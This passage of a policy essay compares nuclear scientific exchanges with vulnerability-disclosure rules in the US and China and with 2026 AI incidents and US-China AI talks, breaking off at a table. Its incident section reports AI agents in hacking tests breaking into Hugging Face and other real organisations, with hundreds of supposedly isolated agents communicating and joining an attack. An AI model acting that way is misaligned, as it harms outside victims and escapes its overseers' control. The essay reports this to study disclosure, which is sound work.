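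The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 went much further because both governments ran it. Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. They recorded seismic waves and also lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed gave an estimate of the explosion's size. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the 1974 treaty took effect that December.

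Both governments already wanted to settle the dispute, and the experiment gave them evidence that neither had to accept on trust. It would also reveal something about each side's test site and equipment, so they negotiated beforehand exactly what the visitors could bring and record.

### How weapons laboratories worked together after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, American officials feared that Russia would lose control of its weapons, its nuclear material or its unpaid scientists. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, first visited its Russian counterpart in 1992. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes the programme that followed. American and Russian weapons scientists began with basic research, which gave them practice in working together without discussing bomb designs.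 They then moved on to systems for guarding and counting nuclear material. In 1994 the two governments signed an agreement that let the laboratories exchange information on the safety and security of warheads.

The order of these steps fits Ding's argument. The scientists were also near equals. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, so each side had something to learn. Hecker believes that American help prevented a nuclear security disaster in Russia. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe how much material thieves would have stolen without the programme. Russian institutes also urgently needed American money, which gave them a reason to cooperate that a richer rival would not have.

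### How the exchange with China began and ended

Contact between the American and Chinese weapons laboratories grew out of ordinary science. In 1978 Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation interested mainly in nuclear physics, fusion and lasers. He knew one of the American physicists from a research institute in Copenhagen. Few people outside China's nuclear establishment knew that Yang also had close ties to the weapons programme. Over the next 16 years he arranged visits that an ordinary professor could not have arranged.

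Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982. His hosts let him walk through the test tunnels, and he took rock samples back for Los Alamos to analyse. American seismologists wanted to know how the ground there carried seismic waves, the same problem that troubled the test treaty with Moscow. The Chinese also asked him for help with permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Agnew took the request to Washington, but the Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. That was a strained reading, since the treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to get them, and China already had them. Agnew thought the refusal was short-sighted.

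By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues at Los Alamos had concluded that China's weapons probably lacked one-point safety, which requires that a warhead produce no significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off at a single point by accident. China also seemed not to use explosives that resist fire and impact, and relied on careful handling instead. Chinese scientists said they wanted to work on weapons safety, and Hecker recommended that topic, along with basic research, to the Department of Energy.

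The State Department approved an exchange in July 1994 but confined it to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Six parts of the US government supervised it because of worries about Chinese spying and China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. The scientists held five major workshops in two years, and in June 1998 they demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing. Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with China's weapons scientists, because the approved topics were not their main work. Hu Side, who had led China's weapons laboratory, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on those topics.

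Each side also used the contact to learn things it had not come to discuss. Three of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990 worked on foreign intelligence, as their hosts knew. When Hecker's team visited the Chinese laboratory in October 1994, its scientists said they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer, but did not mention that they were testing a bomb that week. Hui Zhang, a researcher at Harvard, reports in a later history that this test was a step towards smaller, more advanced warheads.

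The exchange ended in 1999 with the Cox Report, written by a US House committee. The committee first investigated whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. It then examined evidence from a Chinese informant that China had secret information about American warheads, and concluded that China had stolen designs from the United States. The press focused on Los Alamos. China cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and US agencies and members of Congress discouraged their scientists from restoring it.

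A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the intelligence that year. It agreed that spies had obtained classified information and that this had probably sped up China's work, but thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also warned against abandoning scientific contacts, which might improve safety. These findings do not show that the information came from the exchange, and Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of spying at Los Alamos. He has a stake in the question, since he ran the laboratory when much of the contact took place.

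His own account gives critics a different reason for concern. He argues that Chinese visitors were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories trained people, organised research and combined experiments with computer models. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along similar lines. No rule on classified information would have prevented this kind of capability spillover.

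In 2004 Hu told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation. The Chinese general in charge required a letter stating that the earlier exchange had been legal and had benefited both sides. Bush administration officials could agree that it was legal but not that it was beneficial, and no such letter ever came. Cooperation continued with China's civilian institutes and, before the 2008 Olympics, improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities. The Americans could not tell how much of what the civilian institutes learned reached the weapons laboratory.

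### Did the technology or the officials decide the outcome?

Ding and Hecker explain the failure with China differently. Ding says the scientists had not cooperated closely enough to pass on complex safety methods without giving away secrets. Hecker says American officials prevented that cooperation, first by restricting the topics and then by letting the Cox Report end it.

Agnew's failed request supports Hecker. The United States had described basic locks to the Soviet Union 20 years earlier, when the two countries' weapons scientists had almost no contact, so it did not need trust between scientists to give China a similar description. Officials refused the request on legal grounds. Hecker does not say whether the Chinese wanted modern locks, and if they did, the request is a weaker counterexample. It also came before the period that Ding studies.

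But the two explanations mostly concern different stages. Officials decide whether scientists may meet and what they may discuss, and the scientists' experience of each other affects how much they can then share. With Russia, Washington let the scientists start with basic research and move on to warheads. With China, it allowed only a few security topics, so the scientists never completed the stage in which Ding expects trust to develop. More contact might still not have been enough, because China had conducted only about 45 nuclear tests and stood to learn far more than it could teach, which would have made the same safety advice a larger concession to China than to Russia.

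### What the Pugwash meetings contributed

The Pugwash Conferences, named after the Canadian village where they began in 1957, bring scientists from rival countries together to discuss nuclear weapons and war. They shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Their supporters credit them with helping to produce several arms control treaties, and the best evidence for this comes from the negotiations over a nuclear test ban.

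In 1962 the United States wanted inspectors to visit the Soviet Union after suspicious tremors, because instruments abroad could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet government regarded inspections as spying. At an unofficial Pugwash meeting in London that September, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations as a partial substitute. By December the idea had reached Khrushchev, who offered to accept three of the stations on Soviet soil.

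The idea did not produce the treaty, however. Khrushchev would accept only two or three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted at least seven. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, so it needed no stations. Other events can explain why the leaders settled for a partial ban. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, people in many countries were alarmed by radioactive fallout, and Khrushchev's relations with China were getting worse.

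The Dartmouth Conference, a series of meetings between prominent American and Soviet citizens that began in 1960, played a smaller part in the same negotiations. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had privately said two to four inspections would be enough, while Kennedy insisted the number was eight to ten. In April 1963 Norman Cousins, the magazine editor who had helped found the conference, visited Khrushchev and, at Kennedy's request, assured him that the misunderstanding was honest.

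Pugwash's influence on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is harder to judge. In the mid-1960s, American participants argued that such defences would lead the other side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders still rejected this argument in 1967 but signed the treaty five years later. Pugwash may have slowly persuaded them, but any of three other developments in those years could have changed their minds without it. Both countries found that missile defences were expensive and easy to overwhelm, the United States began to build its own, and satellites made it easier to check whether a rival was keeping to a limit.

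The American opening to China raises a similar problem. Hecker cites the historian Pete Millwood, who argues that scientific exchange between 1966 and 1978 helped the two governments establish formal relations. But American scientists made little progress until President Nixon went to Beijing in 1972, so scientific contact may have sped up a rapprochement that politicians had started. Hecker also cites Brad Roberts's assessment of later US-China nuclear dialogues, which found that they improved each side's understanding of the other but did not lead to lasting policy changes.

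Pugwash supplied ideas and personal contacts that governments could use, but there is much less evidence that it led them to agreements they did not already want.

### Who carried the knowledge and who gave permission

As the following table shows, the people who exchanged the most sensitive knowledge worked or had worked on weapons, and were rarely independent academics. At least one government had approved the contact.

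| Exchange | Who carried it | Official position |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear locks, 1961–1963 | US officials | The Kennedy administration chose to disclose the principle |
| Seismic stations, 1986 | University seismologists | Moscow approved; the Reagan administration gave no support |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Weapons scientists and officials | Both governments negotiated the rules |
| Russian laboratories, from 1992 | Weapons scientists | Both governments approved |
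| Chinese laboratories, 1994–1999 | Weapons and civilian laboratory scientists | Washington restricted the topics |

The seismic stations are the exception. The American seismologists had no official backing and no secrets to give away, yet they obtained useful data. But they depended on Soviet permission, which had limits, as the switched-off instruments show.

In 1994, Yang Fujia told Hecker that the Chinese weapons laboratory could receive him directly if he came as a scientist, but that he would have to go through the military if he came as an official. Yang added that there could be "no mixing" of the two. The laboratory's director could sign agreements with foreign scientists on his own authority, provided the agreements complied with Chinese law. Scientific contact was therefore easier to arrange than official contact, though still within limits set by the state.

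After 1999, universities kept up part of the exchange, but it still relied on what the participants had learned in secret laboratories. Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005 and used its centre in Beijing to meet analysts from the institute that models China's warheads. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes the technical work from 2014 to 2020, which included security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. The participants discussed many of the subjects that the laboratories had hoped to cover, and both sides reported to their governments. Most meetings took place in China because it severely restricted its participants' foreign travel after 2013.

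Unofficial contact on nuclear security continues. In July 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and two Chinese organisations held a dialogue at a training centre near Beijing that the American and Chinese governments had opened together ten years earlier. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

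An AI accident in one country can harm its rivals, as a nuclear accident can. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the example of permissive action links to argue that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer to protect itself. It also concludes that experts who have already worked together can make later cooperation possible.

Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology also applies to AI safety. A general warning about agent hijacking is like the description of a basic lock, since a Chinese engineer can act on it without meeting the American who discovered the vulnerability. Making a particular military agent safe is more like working on a modern warhead, because the engineers would need to know how the agent was trained, what it is connected to and how soldiers use it, each of which may be secret.

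The nuclear comparison is weakest for civilian AI. State laboratories held most nuclear weapons knowledge, so little of it could cross a border without a government's consent. Companies and universities can publish a general failure mode in AI without asking officials, and a rival can often check for it in its own systems. Western experts had no RBMK reactor of their own to check for the fault in the control rods.

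Capability spillover is also a bigger worry with AI than with nuclear weapons, since a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. RAND therefore suggests that avoiding technical cooperation and discussing risk management or incident reporting instead may be safer. That advice is in tension with Ding's argument, because rivals who avoid technical work may never develop the trust they need for complex problems. Incident reporting is also not an easy substitute. The Soviet report on Chernobyl, presented in Vienna, was detailed and persuasive, but it left out a fault that readers abroad could not discover for themselves.

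Verification is also harder for AI. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, and in 1988 scientists could compare the tremors recorded abroad with measurements taken beside the bomb. An AI agent that fails inside a military network may leave no trace that outsiders can detect, and the evidence is in logs that the owner controls and could alter. A joint experiment on AI would need some other signal that both sides could trust.

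The nuclear exchanges were slow, too. Sixteen years passed between Yang's first visit to Los Alamos and the official exchange with China, but AI developers replace their models within months. Relationships between scientists can outlast any one model, so the delay matters less if those relationships begin before a crisis. But some of the scientists would need to know how military AI fails and have permission to talk about it. Civilian researchers can publish faults in the systems they can test, but the nuclear cases include no example of academics making up for a government's silence about faults in its secret weapons.

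## Who was told about software flaws and AI incidents, and when

Governments also keep flaws in ordinary software secret, and these secrets are easier to study than nuclear ones. Software makers log thousands of flaws with dates, so researchers can estimate how long a flaw stays unknown to others. A software flaw also closely resembles a specific vulnerability in an AI system, and people in rival countries often run the same product.

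Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day until a fix is available, and they call code that takes advantage of a flaw an exploit. A government that discovers a zero-day can tell the maker, which protects everyone who uses the product. Or it can keep the flaw secret so that its spies, police or armed forces can use it, which leaves all those users exposed.

### How the United States decides whether to reveal a flaw

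The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which several agencies decide together what to do with a flaw that one of them has found or acquired. The White House set out the rules in a charter in November 2017. Suppose an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and also helps to protect government systems, finds a way into a widely used e-mail program. The process then runs as follows:

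1. The NSA submits the flaw to the VEP's secretariat, which the NSA itself runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it. The flaw must be new and not publicly known.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies the other member agencies, which include the CIA and the departments of State, Commerce and Homeland Security.
3. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to accept the recommendation or object.
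4. If an agency objects, specialists from the agencies concerned have seven business days to look for an agreement.
5. If they fail, a board of officials from the member agencies votes, and the majority wins. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
6. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker, within seven business days if possible. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the flaw every year.

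A contested disclosure can therefore take about four weeks, plus the wait for the board to meet. The agencies consider how many people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much harm an attacker could do and how much intelligence the flaw would provide. They also consider the effect on American companies and on relations with other countries. Some flaws are exempt from this review because a foreign partner or private seller supplied them on condition of secrecy.

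Rival countries benefit from a disclosure, although their governments take no part in it, because the maker sends the same repair to customers in Shanghai and Chicago. This works only for products used in both China and the United States. If the flaw is in a Chinese product that few Americans use, disclosing it protects few Americans and gives up a way into Chinese systems, so the agencies have little reason to do so.

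Outsiders can't check how well the agencies strike this balance. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that the public knows little about how many flaws the government holds or what they are like. It also notes that secret flaws can be stolen. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools that belonged to the NSA, and one of the flaws those tools exploited made the WannaCry computer worm possible. Estimates of how often others independently discover a flaw don't account for the risk of theft.

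### How China's rules send flaws to the state

The American process covers only flaws that the government holds. Private researchers in the United States can tell the maker, the public or nobody. China's rules also cover flaws that companies and private researchers find. Three government bodies issued these rules together in July 2021 and brought them into effect that September (Duan and Xie, 2021). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has overall charge of supervising flaws in network products.

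*Sleight of hand*, a study for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), gives the fullest public account of where the reports go. A company doing business in China must report a flaw in its products to the ministry within 48 hours of discovering it, usually long before a fix is ready. The ministry passes the report to the police ministry and to China's national computer emergency team. That team runs a database and shares its contents with partner organisations, which are supposed to use them to protect their customers.

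One of these partners is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another is a security company that has worked for the Chinese military and that American investigators linked to the hacking of a large health insurer. So when a company reports a flaw for defensive reasons, people whose job is to break into foreign computers can learn of it before it is fixed.

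The evidence that Chinese spies can see these reports is stronger than the evidence that they use them. Cary and Del Rosso reconstructed the route mainly from regulations and published membership lists, which show who has access. Microsoft reported that Chinese hacking groups used more zero-days after the rules took effect and considered the rules a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws that others submit to the government. The commission advises the US Congress on the security risks of trade with China, so evidence from less interested parties would make the claim more convincing. Recorded Future, a private security company, provided some in 2017, when it found signs that the ministry had delayed publishing serious flaws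 so that hackers could use them.

That ministry also has its own supply of software flaws from private companies. Cary and Del Rosso found that 151 companies, which employ at least 1,190 researchers who look for flaws, give it at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. They consider it almost certain that the ministry assesses these flaws for use in attacks.

The rules also restrict individual researchers, who may not publish a flaw before a fix is available unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry, and may not release code that shows how to exploit it. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* summarises one article of the rules as a ban on collecting, selling or publishing information about flaws. Read literally, that would make security research illegal, so the narrower limits that Cary and Del Rosso describe are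 a more plausible account of what officials enforce.

According to Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021), a researcher in China is allowed to give details of an unpublished flaw to the product's maker, even a foreign one, but not to any other person or organisation abroad. If officials treat AI agents as network products, a professor in Beijing who found a way to hijack an American company's agent could warn the company but not send the details to a colleague at Stanford or to the British safety institute. Either might be better placed than the company to check whether other companies' agents have the same flaw.

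A company can get into trouble even when it is allowed to warn a foreign organization about a software flaw. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a component in a huge number of programs worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The warning helped users everywhere, including in China. Chinese regulators then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had not reported the flaw to them. Other companies could see that warning a foreign organization promptly did not excuse them from reporting promptly to Chinese regulators.

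Both governments had already made such contact harder. In 2017 China's police ministry stopped Chinese security experts from travelling to foreign hacking competitions, where contestants win money for showing makers new flaws in their products. One Chinese company said it would prioritize submitting flaws to the Ministry of State Security's database instead. After the United States placed trade restrictions on several Chinese technology companies, those companies reported far fewer flaws to foreign makers, according to an earlier Atlantic Council study.

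China's rules still allow the maker to learn of a flaw and repair it, so the state's head start lasts only until the repair. When American agencies decide to keep a flaw secret, they don't tell the maker, and the secret can last for years. But China collects far more flaws, and nobody outside the state can see whether it also withholds some from makers.

Competition encourages both countries to collect more software flaws. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) describes another Atlantic Council report, based on interviews with hackers and officials, which suggests that the United States must strengthen its supply of exploits to remain competitive. A government that follows this advice holds more flaws and has a stronger reason to keep them secret.

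### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The main danger of keeping a software flaw secret is that someone else will discover it. An agency that keeps a flaw others will find within weeks exposes its own citizens to attack for little benefit, while a flaw nobody else ever finds poses little risk to them unless it is stolen. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often others discover the same flaw and reached very different results.

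*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, used records obtained from a private group that develops exploits, covering more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. In the median year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws the group was holding. The figure was below 1% over 90 days and 40% over all 14 years.

Herr and colleagues examined 2,679 serious flaws reported to four software projects. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it, which happened to 12.7% of the flaws overall. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser, 14% for the Firefox browser and 21.9% for Android phones. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the web, but that figure is based on 57 flaws and poor records. For example, two teams independently found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014,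 but the project's records credit only one.

*Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier, 2017) presented an earlier version of the Harvard study in July 2017. That version put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% a year and suggested that flaws the US government was keeping secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use. The researchers then found that many apparent duplicates in the Chrome records came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting twice. They removed these duplicates, lowered the rates and dropped the estimate about flaws kept by the government.

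If the chance of rediscovery is the same every year, the share of flaws that others have not found after t years is (1 − r)^t, where r is the yearly rate. At 5.7%, for example, others have not found 84% of the flaws after three years (0.943³). The table applies the formula to the main estimates.

| Source of the rate | Found by others each year | Still unknown to others after three years |
|---|---|---|
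| Ablon and Bogart, median year | 5.7% | 84% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 71% |
| Herr and colleagues, all four products | 12.7% | 67% |
| Schneier, top of the earlier range | 20% | 51% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 48% |

An official would expect five in six secrets to last three years based on the first row, but about half based on the last.

Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Ablon and Bogart compared a professional group's private collection with what became public. They suggest that such groups look for different flaws and often examine code by hand, while public flaw hunters rely more on automatic testing. The private collection may therefore resemble an intelligence agency's. Herr and colleagues reply that nobody outside government knows what an agency's collection looks like, so neither study's sample can confidently be assumed to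 resemble it.

The Harvard study probably misses many rediscoveries, because people stop reporting a flaw once the maker has repaired it, and criminals who find one do not report it at all. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of recorded rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. This may mean that a flaw which survives its first months is hard to find and will stay secret for a long time, or that the maker repaired the flaw and so ended the count. The three-year figures in the table depend on a steady rate of rediscovery, which these data do not establish.

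The two studies' results may also be closer than they seem. If outsiders found a steady 5.7% of flaws each year, the average flaw would stay secret for about 17 years. Ablon and Bogart estimate the average at 6.9 years, from 127 flaws with reliable dates, and find that a quarter become known within about 18 months. An average of 6.9 years corresponds to a yearly rate of 13.5% and leaves 65% of flaws unknown to others after three years, close to the Harvard result for all four products. That match may be a coincidence, given how different the samples are. The 5.7% comes from a cruder count of the share of the stock that outsiders found in each one-year period, which varied widely. Quoting it alone makes secrecy look safer than the RAND data suggest.

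### When keeping a flaw is worth the risk

Suppose an agency gains intelligence worth 10 units a year from a software flaw, and anyone else who finds the flaw will do 100 units of damage to the agency's own country. Keeping the flaw secret for another year is worthwhile only if the chance of someone else finding it that year is below 10%. The agency should therefore keep it secret if the chance is 5.7%, but tell the software's maker if it is 12.7%.

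The answer changes if some of the damage falls on others, as most of it did in the earlier illustration of states A and B. If an agency counts only 30% of the damage from a flaw, because the rest falls on foreigners or on companies whose losses do not affect it, it will keep the flaw unless the chance of rediscovery is above 33%. It would therefore keep every flaw at any of the rates in the table. This is a reason to give other departments a vote, as the American process does, though none of them represents users abroad.

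Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* similarly concludes that if others rarely find the same flaws and a flaw lasts long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose one from the NSA's stock. Ablon and Bogart add that a low rate of rediscovery could mean that flaws are very hard to find or that software has a great many of them. If software has a great many, repairing one protects users only slightly, because an attacker can find another. Supporters of disclosure answer that a single flaw in a hospital network or power grid could do so much damage that even a small chance of rediscovery is too high.

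The exploit developers in the RAND data took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a usable flaw, and they finished 71% of their exploits within a month. An agency that learned that someone else had found the same flaw would have about three weeks to warn the software's maker before an equally skilled attacker was ready, but it would often not learn this until the attack.

### What changes when AI looks for flaws

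All these rates date from when people did most of the searching, helped by automatic tools that try large numbers of inputs until a program fails. An AI system that can read code and reason about it could raise the rates considerably. If it tripled the RAND figure to about 17% a year, the share of flaws still unknown to others after three years would fall from 84% to 57%.

One possible reason for the low RAND figure is that spies and public flaw hunters search in different ways. If both give the same code to similar AI models, they are more likely to find the same flaws. But AI may also uncover so many flaws that two searchers rarely report the same one. The 2017 data cannot show which effect is larger, because that depends on how many flaws the software contains and how similar the models are.

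The question became practical in 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. In May 2026, METR, which measures AI models by the length of task they can complete, estimated that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR also warned that its tests are unreliable beyond that length. Finding a serious software flaw and working out how to exploit it often takes a skilled person about that long or longer.

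Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access to selected organisations, including large American software companies, so that they could find and fix flaws in important products before others had similarly powerful tools. Reports in June 2026 described limits on access by foreign nationals.

Under such limits, a Chinese company can't use the model to examine its own products, so it finds their flaws later or not at all. It still receives the fixes that American companies make to software they both use, including open-source components. But anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong, so a fix can also help attackers. The selected companies can prepare before a fix is released, while users elsewhere start preparing only when attackers do.

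Restricting access by nationality also divides people who already work together. Many security and AI researchers at American universities and companies are foreign nationals. If only all-American teams may use the model, a mixed team has to leave out its foreign members to use it, and those members lose access to the model and to what their colleagues find with it. Such a rule would affect many of the researchers who have colleagues in both countries, and they are the most able to carry a safety finding across the border.

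Restricted access to AI makes it attractive for a government to keep software flaws secret, but only for a short time. Suppose the United States keeps a flaw secret while its rivals have no comparable AI. In the first year, the chance that someone else finds it stays at 5.7%. Then the rivals obtain an equally good model, and the chance rises to 40% a year. By the end of the third year, others will have found 66% of such flaws, compared with 16% if the rate had stayed at 5.7%. It would make sense for the agency to tell the software's maker before the rivals catch up, but it must guess when that will be. The American process reviews a secret flaw once a year, which may be too slow when developers replace leading models within months.

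AI creates a different problem under China's rules, because the ministry learns of a flaw within 48 hours but the repair can take much longer. Suppose makers need 90 days to repair each of the 1,955 flaws that the Ministry of State Security's suppliers provide in a year. The ministry would then know of about 480 unrepaired flaws at any time. If AI increased the number of discoveries tenfold and repairs became no faster, it would know of about 4,800. An American agency with early access to the flaws AI finds would also know of more unrepaired flaws. The best protection in either country is faster repair, which AI may also make possible.

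### When companies disclosed AI incidents in 2026

Companies, not governments, controlled much of what the public learned about the AI incidents of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the attacker.

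According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. It published the report on 26 August, the same day as separate investigations by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly, the Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest test dated from April. In another case, 84 days passed between 18 June and the disclosure on 10 September of an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

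The table shows how long each disclosure took.

| Incident | Starting date | Disclosure | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, announcement by the victim | 11 July | 16 July | 5 |
| Hugging Face, OpenAI's full report | 11 July | 26 August | 46 |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 84 |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | April, for the earliest test | 30 July | 91 to 120 |

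OpenAI said nothing about its role for the first nine days because it did not know about it. It spent the next 37 days containing the agents, investigating and writing the report. Some of that time was useful to readers, since an immediate statement could not have explained why the agents behaved as they did. A company can warn the victim at once and publish the explanation later. The figures above measure the time to public disclosure, but the time to a private warning matters more to a victim that has to secure its systems.

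A delay can also put others at risk. Among the Android flaws that Herr and colleagues studied, about 20% were found by a second party within three months. If an incident exposes a weakness in a government portal and the operator is not told for 84 days, someone else has about that long to find it. The 20% figure is only a rough guide for government portals because it comes from phone software.

Public reports of this kind can help a rival's engineers. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A developer in Beijing can check for this general failure mode without knowing OpenAI's secrets. Its engineers can test whether their own agents can communicate when they are meant to be isolated, and whether they stay inside the test.

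The outside investigations also make the account easier to believe, because METR could examine records that only OpenAI had and publish its own conclusions. The Soviet report on Chernobyl had no such check. A Chinese official might still hesitate to rely on what two American investigators found about an American company, particularly since the company controlled what they could see.

More people can end a company's delay than can end a government's secrecy. OpenAI could not stop Hugging Face from announcing the attack, and a journalist, a former employee or a court can also force a company to explain itself. Lawmakers can set deadlines, though legal reporting duties differ between countries. When a government keeps a software flaw secret, the people harmed by it usually don't know there is anything to ask about, and an employee who tells them may be committing a crime. Governments can share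 through an incident channel only what they already know.

These four disclosures cannot show how often AI incidents happen, because nobody knows how many companies have not disclosed theirs. They may also make companies seem to disclose incidents faster than they do. Suppose companies disclosed half of their incidents after 30 days and the other half after 180. Somebody who looked only at incidents from the past three months would see only the first half and conclude that disclosure takes 30 days. The table likewise omits any incident from the summer of 2026 that a company reveals in 2027.

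Whether an incident appears in the sample also depends on the victim. Hugging Face noticed the attack, had the skill to investigate it and was free to announce it. A small company might never have noticed, and an army probably would not have disclosed it. The table contains no incident at a Chinese developer. Chinese companies may have had fewer incidents, disclosed fewer or reported them only to their government, but the table does not show which.

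If OpenAI had been testing the same agents for the Pentagon, the public would probably have learned much less about the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face could still have announced that someone had broken into its systems, but officials could have classified the explanation for ten years or more. Developers in other countries would then have known that an attack had happened, but not that AI agents could carry it out on their own.

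## What governments have agreed in talks on AI

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and an incident channel. Neither has said which failures it would report to the other. Apart from one declaration that many countries signed, the only records are the summaries each government wrote after meetings. A promise is easier to rely on when both summaries include it than when only one official has described it.

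### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a joint declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They accepted that the most advanced AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and resolved to identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they test for dangerous abilities. No government committed to reporting failures. On the second day of the meeting, a smaller group of countries, which did not include China, backed government testing of new models.

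Two weeks later President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and authorised talks on AI between their governments. Officials held them in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two governments' summaries of the talks. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected strongly to American restrictions on their AI industry, such as export controls on chips.

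Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times more bluntly that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The former officials it names served under Biden, so this is mostly one side's version. China's summary confirms that its delegation complained about export controls, but not that it lacked interest in runaway AI.

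The two delegations also had different aims. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and treated the talks as a way to manage particular risks. China sent its foreign ministry's department for North America, supported by technical ministries, and in Geopolitechs' view Beijing mainly wanted to steady the whole relationship. Diplomats with that aim would be expected to raise US chip restrictions, one of the largest grievances in the relationship. They also had reason to doubt American warnings, since Fearon's account of private information would predict that a country is hard to convince to slow down when the advice comes from a rival already restricting its computing power.

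Biden and Xi met for the last time in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that they had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China's summary included a similar sentence. This covers only the decision to launch, so an AI system could still interpret radar signals or recommend targets. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The promise required no change in American policy, which had required human control since 2022. Sullivan valued it as proof that the two countries could reach some agreement on AI, and he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found little interest.

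### What the two governments published in September 2026

That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. After Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that it was hard to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other".

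*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a more specific proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made to Vice Premier He Lifeng at a meeting in New York on 20 September. Each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The Americans kept export controls off the agenda. China's summary of the meeting listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the proposal.

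Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted that day in *Before the first AI crisis*. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet that included the dialogue and the channel, and China published its own list of eight points. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both in English, and Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) gives China's list in the original Chinese.

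| Point | White House | Chinese government |
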